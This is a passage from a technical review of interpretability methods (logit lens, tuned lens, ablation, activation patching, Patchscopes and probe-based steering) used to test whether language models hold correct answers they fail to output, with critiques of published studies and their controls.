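| Never rises | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 5,200 | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| Rises, then falls | 8,000 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Rises, but stays behind a rival | 8,500 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the correct answer never rises in rank, this suggests failed recall or a misaligned output. If it rises and then falls, this suggests late override. If it stays in second place, a rival scored higher, perhaps because people often write the rival in similar contexts. In yes-or-no tasks, a misplaced threshold can also keep the correct answer in second place.

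### An early attempt to sort factual errors

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the lens to divide factual errors into two kinds. They gave Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel, such as "The capital city of France is". They applied the lens to what each feed-forward block added at the last token of the subject ("France") and recorded the true answer's best rank in any layer.

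An error counted as a failure to retrieve knowledge about the subject if the true answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary. Otherwise, it counted as a failure to select the right answer from what the model had retrieved. Selection failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

The top 1% is a loose standard because it includes 320 tokens in Llama-2, and taking the best layer makes it looser. A token with a 1% chance of qualifying in each of 32 independent layers has a 27.5% chance of qualifying at least once (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers aren't independent, which lowers this figure. But the correct answer may be more likely to qualify than a random token, because it is usually a name related to the subject and many related names may rank highly.

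A better test would apply the same rule to equally plausible wrong answers. Suppose a model outputs Sydney as the capital of Australia. If Melbourne enters the top 1% as often as Canberra does, the model has retrieved Australian cities but hasn't necessarily identified the capital. Yu and colleagues compared wrong outputs with correct ones, for which the true answer nearly always entered the top 1%, but they didn't run this control.

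Their division between selection and retrieval failures does reflect some real difference. Adding random noise to the subject's input vectors made the models prefer the true answer in about 55% of tries for selection failures and 14% for retrieval failures. In the selection failures, the subject was also more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one. A strong competing answer could explain this at least as well as a late layer that suppresses the truth.

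### When the lens misreads a layer

The lens can miss an answer that the middle layers hold in a form the unembedding doesn't read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). That paper proposes first passing each layer's vector through a trained translation:

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

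Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. Researchers train them on text so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final output, while leaving the model unchanged.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which can hide an override. If a late layer regularly replaces right answers with wrong ones, a lens trained on similar questions can learn to predict the wrong answer from the middle layers, and the plot will show no reversal. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found this problem in the opposite case, where middle layers favour a wrong answer and late layers correct it. The measured effect shrank when the lens was trained on the same kind of text as the test, and returned when it was trained on general text.

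The plain lens can err in the other direction. In Llama-3-8B, it measured the middle layers' lean towards wrong answers as 0.72. When Deng moved the same vectors into a neutral prompt and measured their effect on the output, the lean was only 0.023.

Another problem is that an answer may take several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Researchers often track only the first token, which different answers may share, as New York and New Delhi do. Rana also tracked first tokens, but got similar results when repeating the main analyses on the 1,071 prompts whose target was a single token.

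Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. With two candidates, if the right answer's logit goes from 0.1 above its rival's to 0.1 below, its probability falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but its rank drops from first to second. In early layers, where the lens spreads probability thinly over the vocabulary, a tiny change can move a token by thousands of places. Plotting the logit margin between the right answer and its rival alongside the rank helps to show how large the underlying change is.

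### When multiple-choice answers become fixed

If late override were common, stopping a model before its final layer should often improve its accuracy. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, provide data on this for four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They applied the lens to 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and ranked only the four option letters. In each model, the letter it finally chose jumped towards first place at one layer, which was nearly always the same across benchmarks.

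The table gives the percentage of questions on which the right letter ranked first. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions.

| Model | Fixing layer | CommonsenseQA: before, at, final | SuperGPQA: before, at, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26, 87, 86 | 24, 40, 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 24, 63, 80 | 29, 41, 32 |
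| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 30, 56, 72 | 27, 36, 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45, 68, 76 | 27, 33, 37 |

Accuracy rose between the fixing layer and the final layer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It fell by one point for Qwen on CommonsenseQA and by nine for Llama on SuperGPQA. With only 100 questions, even a nine-point fall could be partly due to chance. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on other SuperGPQA questions, its late layers raised accuracy by nine points.

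So late layers usually help on these benchmarks, but they may override right answers on some questions. A gain of 17 points could consist of 20 corrections and three new errors per 100 questions. The near-chance accuracy before the fixing layer doesn't prove that the model had no answer yet, because the lens tracked only the option letters, and the model may select an option's content before its letter.

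### Counting letters

The best-known recent claim of late override comes from the counting study by Datta and colleagues (April 2026). They asked base and chat versions of six models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. Base Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while base Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

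Probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the Qwen2.5-3B probe stayed below 80%. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost before it reaches that position, where a late layer could override it.

Datta and colleagues then took about 100 wrong answers and used the lens to track the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right one. They treated any widening of this gap as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9 and the last feed-forward block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the widening (7.5 points) came from the last feed-forward block. The larger models and the chat versions showed similar patterns.

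However, the gap has to widen at some layer whenever the model answers wrongly, because the lens usually gives both answers a probability near zero in early layers, and the model's answer is ahead by definition at the end. The gap can also widen while the right answer is becoming more probable. If the right answer goes from 5% to 20% and the wrong one from 6% to 40%, the gap grows from 1 point to 20.

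Following correct answers through the same layers would help show whether Qwen's last layers suppress the right answer or push towards 1 on every question. If they push towards 1 every time, they raise the right answer whenever the count is 1. That push would be a misplaced threshold that arises in late layers, and no layer would need to respond to the right answer and suppress it.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) compares wrong and correct plus and minus signs that models write in long calculations. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over the correct one peaked in the last quarter of the network. When the model wrote the correct sign, its lead usually peaked just as late, so a late peak doesn't indicate an error. On determinants, two late layers in Qwen-2.5-72B pushed towards minus whether the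 model was writing a plus or a minus. If the study had covered only wrongly written minus signs, these layers would have seemed to suppress the correct answer.

Datta and colleagues copied activations between prompts, a method the next section describes, and found that one attention head in Qwen's late layers lowered the right answer's score. This gives their account some causal support. But they didn't remove any of the components they blamed, so they haven't shown that the model would count correctly without the head.

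### A falling rank without an override

A late fall can also be what the user wants. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions without using the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. On prompts that strongly called for the forbidden word, the word's final probability was 93% without the instruction and 22% when the model obeyed it. When the model obeyed, the lens showed the word's probability rising until about layer 25 of 28 and then falling.

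Rana also shows why researchers should check whether a pattern they find in failures appears in successes too. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain the failures.

A fall that starts from chance is weaker evidence than one that starts from a clear lead. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a model that reads images and text on questions with one short correct option and three long wrong ones. On the 144 of 200 questions the model got wrong, the correct option's average probability fell from 0.25 to 0.10, while that of each wrong option rose from 0.25 to 0.31. Since all four options started equal, the early layers showed no preference for the correct one that later layers could override. The four probabilities add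 up to about 1, so what the paper describes as late layers amplifying the wrong options and suppressing the correct one is a single change.

The correct answer can rank above a wrong one in a middle layer by chance. If two answers swap ranks at random in the middle layers, the correct one will be ahead at any given layer in half of the questions that the model eventually gets wrong. Researchers can check for this by counting how often a wrong answer leads before the model gives a correct one. They should also choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another.

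### Removing the component

The best test of override is to remove the suspected component and see whether the right answer returns. Suppose the right answer leads its rival by 2 logits until a late block lowers its margin by 3, leaving it 1 logit behind. Without that block, the right answer should win by 2. But later layers sometimes compensate for the removal, so override isn't ruled out if the right answer fails to return.

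A good test also removes randomly chosen components of the same kind and counts how many correct answers the removal spoils. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a clear example of suppression in a transformer trained on Sudoku. Some attention heads seemed to suppress digits already present in a particular part of the grid. The researchers replaced the output of three such heads, one at a time, with its average over many puzzles. The logits of the illegal digits rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in a control comparison fell slightly. The result shows that attention heads can suppress an answer, although here the suppression was useful.

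Halawi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that late layers override right answers. They showed models a series of solved examples with either correct or false labels, then gave them classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Then they switched off all the attention heads or all the feed-forward blocks in the late layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets.

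| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, no late attention | False examples, no late feed-forward | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, no late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost to false examples and lowered the score by only about 1 point when the examples were correct. The researchers adjusted each label's probability for its typical level across the dataset, so a constant bias towards one label can't explain the gain. In GPT-NeoX, removing late attention didn't help.

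They then narrowed the cause to five of GPT-J's heads, selected because they attended to false labels on a toy dataset. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct examples on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

Halawi and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, which can disrupt a model by giving later layers unfamiliar input. Replacing an output with its average usually disrupts the model less. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) found that the two methods ranked layers similarly by importance but gave different effect sizes. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions about which components matter than about how much they matter.

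Removing the late layers' contributions can also show that those layers were correcting errors. Deng cancelled the contributions of the last 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's layers on pairs of prompts that differed in a negation or a similar detail. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. But among the third of items where the middle layers had leaned most towards the wrong answer, 11% of decisions flipped, compared with none in the third where they had leaned least.

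### Has anyone shown it for ordinary facts?

The lens sometimes ranks the correct answer first at an earlier layer when a model goes on to answer a factual question wrongly. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) found that correct answers reached the top rank across the layers 30% of the time when the output was wrong and 78% of the time when it was right. The paper attributes the errors to failed recall, and the lower figure is consistent with that. In some of the 30%, though, later layers could have overridden an answer the model had recalled, or the correct answer could have briefly ranked first by chance.

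*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) comes closer to a causal test. When GPT-2 models named the capitals of countries, the final layer suppressed the correct prediction. Subtracting a constant vector from the residual stream at that layer, or masking some of the attention, reduced the suppression. Both techniques also worked in other models and tasks. The paper suggests that the final layer protects against overconfidence, but it tested its explanation of the final feed-forward block only in the GPT-2 family. Suppression can also lower the probability of the right answer without making the model give a wrong one.

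There is therefore good causal evidence for late override in classification with misleading examples, at least in GPT-J. The evidence for counting is only suggestive, because Datta and colleagues did not remove any components and Venkatesh's ablation results could have other explanations. For ordinary factual questions, no published study appears to have shown that removing a late component corrects many wrong answers while removing random components does not.

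## Copying activations from a prompt that works to one that fails

Removing a late component can show that it blocks an answer, but researchers first have to suspect that component. With activation patching, they can search the whole network. They need a question that the model answers correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. They copy an activation from the successful run into the failing one and check whether the model then answers correctly.

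### Three runs and a recovery score

Suppose a model completes "The capital city of Australia is" with "Canberra" but "Australia's capital city is" with "Sydney". Lincroft and colleagues explain in their introduction to patching that the experiment takes three runs. In the first, the researchers run the model on the working prompt and save its activations. In the second, they run it on the failing prompt to get a baseline. In the third, they run it on the failing prompt again and replace the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position with the one saved from the first run. Later layers then compute from the new vector as usual.

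The margin here is the logit for "Canberra" minus the logit for "Sydney". The recovery score compares the margins from the three runs:

recovery = (patched margin − failing margin) / (working margin − failing margin)

If the working margin is 2.0, the failing margin is −1.0 and the patched margin is 1.4, recovery is (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8. The patch has closed 80% of the gap between the two runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative recovery means it made the answer worse.

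In this example, the model switches to "Canberra" once the margin passes 0, at a recovery of only one third. Researchers should therefore report how many answers changed as well as the average recovery. The average can also be unstable when the two original margins are close. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, a shift of 0.3 counts as a recovery of 1.5.

Many patching experiments create the failing run artificially. For example, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to images and then restored one component at a time to show which components carry information about the image. Patching between two wordings of a prompt examines an error that the model makes without interference.

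Researchers can also copy the failing activation into the working run. If the margin is 2.0 in the working run and −1.0 in the failing run, a copy that lowers the working margin to −0.4 removes 80% of the difference. If the margin barely falls, the model can reach the answer by another route. The working activation is then sufficient to restore the answer in the failing run but not necessary for producing it.

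### Reading the map of layers and positions

Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of recovery scores. The table below shows three invented maps for a 32-layer model. "Subject" means the last token of the name, here "Australia".

| Fault in the failing run | Subject, layer 5 | Subject, layer 25 | Last token, layer 5 | Last token, layer 15 | Last token, layer 25 | Last token, layer 32 |
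|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model doesn't retrieve the fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Last token doesn't request the fact | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer gets lost before the output | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If patching the subject's tokens in early layers restores the correct answer, this suggests that the model failed to retrieve the right information about Australia, but that its later layers can use it. Patching those tokens at layer 25 is too late, because attention has already copied information from them to the last token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found a similar early-layer pattern in models that take images as input. Each was built on a text model, and copying in that text model's early feed-forward activations restored much of their factual recall.

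Recovery only at the last token in late layers is weak evidence of failed output, because recovery there is nearly automatic. The next token depends only on the last position's vector after the final layer, so copying that vector reproduces the working prompt's output exactly, whatever caused the failure. Even a few layers earlier, the working prompt's vector at that position usually contains the answer already.

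The evidence for failed output is therefore that patching elsewhere doesn't restore the answer. This evidence is weak because a patch at one place can miss information spread over several. Some maps of patching effects also don't single out any location. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching single layers in LLaMA-2 13B had an average effect of about zero at every depth. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it gave full recovery or more at every depth, even on control items.

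Recovering the right answer by patching an early layer can also mislead, because the patch changes everything that later layers compute from it. If the failing prompt's wording causes a late layer to suppress the right answer, a patch at layer 5 may prevent the suppression. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) warns that a successful restoration shows what an intervention can do but not how the failure came about. If a probe also found "Canberra" in the middle layers of the unpatched failing run, it would be more likely that the model had retrieved the answer and lost it later.

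The two wordings also limit what a map can show. The vector at a token depends only on that token and the text before it, so "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of Australia:" produce identical vectors at "Australia", and patching there can't change anything. In the Canberra example, by contrast, the failing prompt starts with "Australia", so the vector there can't reflect that the question is about a capital.

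### Choosing the donor

What a patch transfers depends on the layer as well as the position. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patched the last token's activation between prompts with different languages, relations and subjects. It found that, through successive layers, this token first encodes which relation the prompt asks about, then the language, and finally the answer.

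Researchers can test whether the copied vector carries a request or an answer by using a donor prompt with the same wording as the original donor but about a different fact. Suppose they copy the last token's vector from "The capital city of Canada is" into the failing prompt about Australia. If the model then outputs "Canberra", the vector supplied a request for a capital. If it outputs "Ottawa", the vector supplied an answer. If it still outputs "Sydney", but the original donor about Australia restores "Canberra", the original donor supplied something specific to Australia.

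Another control uses a donor prompt that also fails, such as a third wording that produces "Sydney". If this donor restores "Canberra" as often as the working prompt does, the patch may only be disturbing the failing run. But a run that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) recovered correct answers to mathematics problems by copying states from step-by-step solutions, including some with wrong final answers. Researchers therefore also need to test random vectors of the same length. In that study, 20.7% of the successful patches still worked with random vectors.

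Token positions must also correspond. The activation at the subject's last token in the working prompt should replace the one at the subject's last token in the failing prompt, and the same applies to each prompt's final token. Words that appear in only one prompt have no natural counterpart in the other.

As with the logit lens, researchers need to test their chosen layer and position on new questions, because a 32-layer model and a ten-token prompt offer 320 places to patch. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) fixed the component in advance, but each group of new questions contained only six to eleven failures, fewer than the study's preset minimum of 20 for interpreting the result.

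### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have copied activations between paraphrases of factual questions in an ordinary model, so the design is untested on the kind of facts in *Inside-Out*. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) came closest in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, but they used small models that they had taught invented facts.

After training on sentences about fictional countries, such as "The capital of X is Y," Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the tested countries and "- Capital of X:" for none. Copying the last token's vector from the first prompt into the second at layer 4 raised accuracy on the second from 0% to 96.3%. Copying in the other direction reduced accuracy on the first prompt from nearly 100% to 2.3%.

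The next table shows percent accuracy on the failing prompt with different donors. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer, where patching amounts to replacing the colon with "is".

| Donor | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country's capital | 94.8 | 96.3 | 77.9 |
| Another country's capital | 94.8 | 95.1 | 70.1 |
| A country's currency | 94.8 | 94.6 | 75.7 |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8 | 73.4 | 1.8 |
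| Random vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A vector from a prompt about another country restored the right capital almost as often as one from a prompt about the same country. The patch therefore supplied a reusable signal for retrieving a fact the model had already learned, not the fact itself. Adding a single fixed direction had much the same effect. This is good evidence that whether these models recall a fact depends on the prompt, though a late layer could still be suppressing the capital whenever the prompt ends in a colon.

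Patching the country's token restored nothing at any layer. But both prompts have "Capital of" or "capital of" just before the country, so the country's vectors in the two prompts were probably already similar.

The result may not apply to facts learned in pre-training. Each invented fact appeared about eleven times, always in the same sentence pattern, which may make the model's recall depend unusually strongly on the wording. The effect was also weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 60.3% of the colon prompts correctly without a patch.

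In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary model and carefully controlled the donor prompts, which were translations rather than paraphrases. They took 148 multiple-choice questions about short passages that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian, and copied vectors from the English runs into the Italian ones. When they copied the last token's vector, the share of corrected answers rose from layer 16 and reached almost 100% at the final layer, as expected, because the model computes its output from that vector. When they copied the second-to-last token's vector, the share rose sharply at layer 14 and fell in late layers, after the relevant information had already reached the last token.

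As a control, they copied activations from an unrelated English question whose correct option had the same letter. At layer 14 of the second-to-last token, copying from the matching question corrected 68.9% of the errors. This includes 41.2% that only the matching question corrected and 27.7% that the unrelated question also corrected, perhaps because it supplied the right letter. The passages contained the information needed, so these errors concern understanding a text rather than recalling a fact.

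*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) patches between paraphrases, but of political statements, which have no correct answer. Four models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. Copying the last token's vector from the original statement into the reworded one restored the original rating best in middle to late layers. The researchers patched only that token, where recovery in late layers is expected, and they note that their method doesn't find where the shift in rating originates.

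Average recovery can differ from the share of answers corrected. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) examined 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when the question was reworded. They separated the activations at layer 17 into features and found one that responded to formal clinical language. Undoing the change in that feature recovered 44.8% of the margin on average but reversed only 23 of the 158 answers.

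Patching one feature or direction can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a risk that patching a whole activation doesn't carry. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that patching certain directions could make a model give the Colosseum's location for the Eiffel Tower, even though replacing the entire feed-forward activation had almost no effect.

A test on ordinary facts would need questions that a model reliably gets right in one wording and wrong in another. Such questions may be scarce, since Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing WikiProfile questions had little overall effect. Researchers might have to screen thousands of facts to find them.

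### Back-patching and Patchscopes

Patching can also help when no wording of the prompt works. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied prompts that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected cases in which a model could name the performer (John Lennon) and his spouse (Yoko Ono) separately but failed on the combined prompt. They suspected that the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse.

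To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt. This technique, called back-patching, gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. It corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the token patched.

A question counts as corrected in these figures if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Choosing the layers in advance would give a fairer estimate.

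Biran and colleagues located the intermediate answer using Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It copies a vector into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector encodes. The prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x". Researchers replace the vector for "x" with the one they want to read. If the model writes about John Lennon, they conclude that the vector encoded him. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can produce names that are several tokens long.

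In four of the six models, the intermediate answer (Lennon in the example) appeared later on average on failed prompts than on successful ones, which only modestly supports the timing explanation. Patchscopes also produced the correct final answer from the last token's vectors in 33% to 65% of the failures.

This apparent evidence of hidden knowledge comes from a lenient test. The researchers sampled three texts for every combination of source and target layer, or roughly 3,000 texts per question in a 32-layer model. The model also keeps computing after the patch. If a vector encodes Lennon and a request for his spouse, later layers could retrieve Yoko Ono even if the vector didn't contain her name.

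### Moving an answer between multiple-choice prompts

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched activations between versions of a multiple-choice question that had the correct option in different positions. The patches showed where in the model the answer letter is determined. They didn't repair errors, because the models answered both versions correctly.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the last token's vector at layer 24 mattered most for switching the answer to the donor prompt's letter, and the effect came mainly from a single attention head. When the two prompts used different symbols, such as Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D, layer 29 mattered most. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

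A patch from layer 24 or later could therefore correct a failing multiple-choice prompt just by transferring a letter. To avoid this, researchers can put the correct option under a different letter in the donor prompt. The model would then answer wrongly if the patch transferred the letter, but could still answer correctly if it transferred information about the content.

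## Steering along probe directions to repair the answer

Researchers can steer a model by shifting its activations along a direction taken from a probe. Unlike activation patching, this doesn't require a second prompt that already produces the right answer. Better answers after steering don't prove that the model already had the knowledge, because the direction also carries information from the probe's training labels, and the improvement may come from that information.

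### What adding a direction does

A linear probe gives an activation *h* the score w · h + b. The simplest kind of steering adds α times the probe's weights *w* to *h* at some layer, which changes the score to

w · (h + αw) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · w)

A positive α always raises the probe's score, because w · w is positive. Whether the model's answer changes depends on the later layers, so steering tests whether the model's output responds to the direction that the probe reads. A probe can be accurate even if the output doesn't respond to that direction, for example by picking up the length of an answer.

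The best direction for reading an answer may also be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, t + n and n, where t is higher for true statements and n is noise. A probe can recover t exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). True and false statements differ on average only in the first number, but steering along the probe's weights also changes the second, which has nothing to do with truth. Researchers therefore often steer along the difference between the average activations of true and false statements.

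### Early results on TruthfulQA

In an early example, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, and they reported that probe accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. That comparison favours the probe, because it only had to label answers as true or false, and labelling every answer false would have been right about 56% of the time.

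They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, changing each head's output *x* to

x′ = x + ασv

where *v* is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. They repeated this for every token the model wrote. The table compares directions, each at its best strength. The first score multiplies the share of written answers that were truthful by the share that were informative, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

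| Direction | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Difference between averages | 42.3 | 28.8 |

Steering along the probe's own weights helped only a little more than steering along a random direction. Steering along the difference between averages worked much better, which is what we would expect if the probe's weights partly served to cancel noise.

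In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score for written answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which measures how often the model gives the correct candidate answer the highest probability, rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Some of the improvement in written answers may have come from more cautious writing, since stronger steering also made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often.

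With 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to learn from, steering brought LLaMA-7B to 43.5%, while putting solved examples in the prompt brought it to 49.5%. But the direction captured more than the quirks of TruthfulQA. Without further tuning, it raised multiple-choice accuracy by 4.7 points on real search queries, 1.5 on trivia and 4.5 on the exam questions in MMLU.

### Two probes on the same activation

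Park and colleagues calculate a separate adjustment for each question instead of pushing every question in the same fixed direction. They use two probes that read the residual stream at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. The knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. Each gives one score per option.

The researchers tried to prevent a preference for certain option positions from creating a gap. They showed each question with its options in several orders and chose the one of 32 prompt formats that gave the most balanced answers.

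The two probes were compared by measuring the angle between the small subspaces of activation space that their weight vectors span. This method finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The average angle across these pairs is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for completely perpendicular ones. In the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in late layers. Random subspaces gave 88.7°.

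As evidence that the two signals lie in separate directions, Park and colleagues report that the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more on benchmarks where the angle between those directions was larger. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result wasn't statistically significant.

Much of that correlation could come from how the probes are trained. When a model answers 91% of questions correctly, as Qwen did on one science benchmark, the two probes train on labels that are 91% identical, so they should have similar weights. When the model is usually wrong, the labels mostly differ, and so should the weights. A better baseline than random subspaces would be the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different questions from the same benchmark. If those probes were also nearly perpendicular, the angle between the knowledge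 and prediction probes would mean little.

### Writing one probe's scores into the other

The repair method, KAPPA, changes the activation so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. For a single option, let *p* be the prediction probe's weight vector, s_P its score and s_K the knowledge probe's score. The update is

h′ = h + p(αs_K − s_P) / (p · p)

Suppose p · p is 4, s_P is −1 and s_K is 3. With α = 1, the method adds exactly one *p* to the activation, which raises the prediction score by 4, from −1 to 3. With several options, *p* becomes a matrix W_P with one column per option, and the scores become vectors:

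h′ = h + W_P(W_PᵀW_P)⁻¹(αs_K − s_P)

This is the smallest change that sets the prediction scores to their new values, and it leaves everything perpendicular to the prediction subspace unchanged.

Setting α to 1 would make the two probes' scores equal, but the main experiments used 30 when steering one layer and 10 when steering several. These larger values make the prediction probe's preferences much stronger than the knowledge probe's. For example, if the knowledge probe gives two options scores of 2 and 1, the corresponding probabilities are 73% and 27%. With α = 30, the prediction scores become 60 and 30, and the second option's probability falls to almost zero.

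The table shows percent accuracy with six layers steered. BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8k contains math word problems, used here in a multiple-choice version.

| Benchmark and model | Model's answers | After steering | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ-Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
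| MMLU STEM, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| MMLU social sciences, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| GSM8k, Qwen3 14B | 63.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

Steering closes most of the gap for Llama on TruthfulQA but only a quarter of it for Qwen. There was no gap on the science and engineering questions of MMLU.

The gap on TruthfulQA also shrinks as models grow. In the Qwen3 family, the knowledge probe leads by 22 points at 4 billion parameters, 14 at 14 billion and about 10 at 32 billion.

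### Does a repaired answer prove that the model had the knowledge?

If the benchmark's answer key replaced the knowledge probe's scores, the same formula would write the correct option into each activation. Accuracy would probably rise even further, though the model would contain no more knowledge than before. An improvement after steering therefore shows that the prediction subspace influences the answer, but it can't show where the correct answers came from.

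The last row of the table is close to the reverse of this experiment, because the knowledge probe was less accurate than Qwen3 14B. The method pulls the model towards the probe's choice, whether or not that choice is right. Steering a single layer raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%.

Park and colleagues checked whether their method only raises the logit of the chosen option's symbol. At the steered layers, the prediction subspace was at an angle of 65° to 70° to the unembedding rows for the option symbols, so they conclude that the method works on something more abstract. That could still be the option's position, which later layers would turn into a symbol, as Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested for Olmo 7B. A position signal could also explain why probes trained on TruthfulQA, which used numbered options, increased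 agreement by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, which used letters.

Free-form answers are a harder test because the model has no options to choose from. When Park and colleagues used the multiple-choice probes to steer Qwen2.5 7B's written answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, a net gain of at most about 20 correct answers out of 817. On GSM8k, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.7%. In the multiple-choice version of GSM8k, the unsteered model had scored 47.8% and the probe 50.3%, so letting the model write its answer, probably with its working, helped far more than the probe could have.

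The small gain on TruthfulQA also doesn't settle whether the model holds the facts. Even if it does, steering along directions that stand for "option 1" or "option 2" might be a poor way to get it to write them.

The evidence for hidden knowledge therefore still depends on the knowledge probe after steering. If the probe could pick the right option through a shortcut that requires no factual knowledge, steering would make the model's answers follow the same shortcut.

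### Passing TruthfulQA without reading the questions

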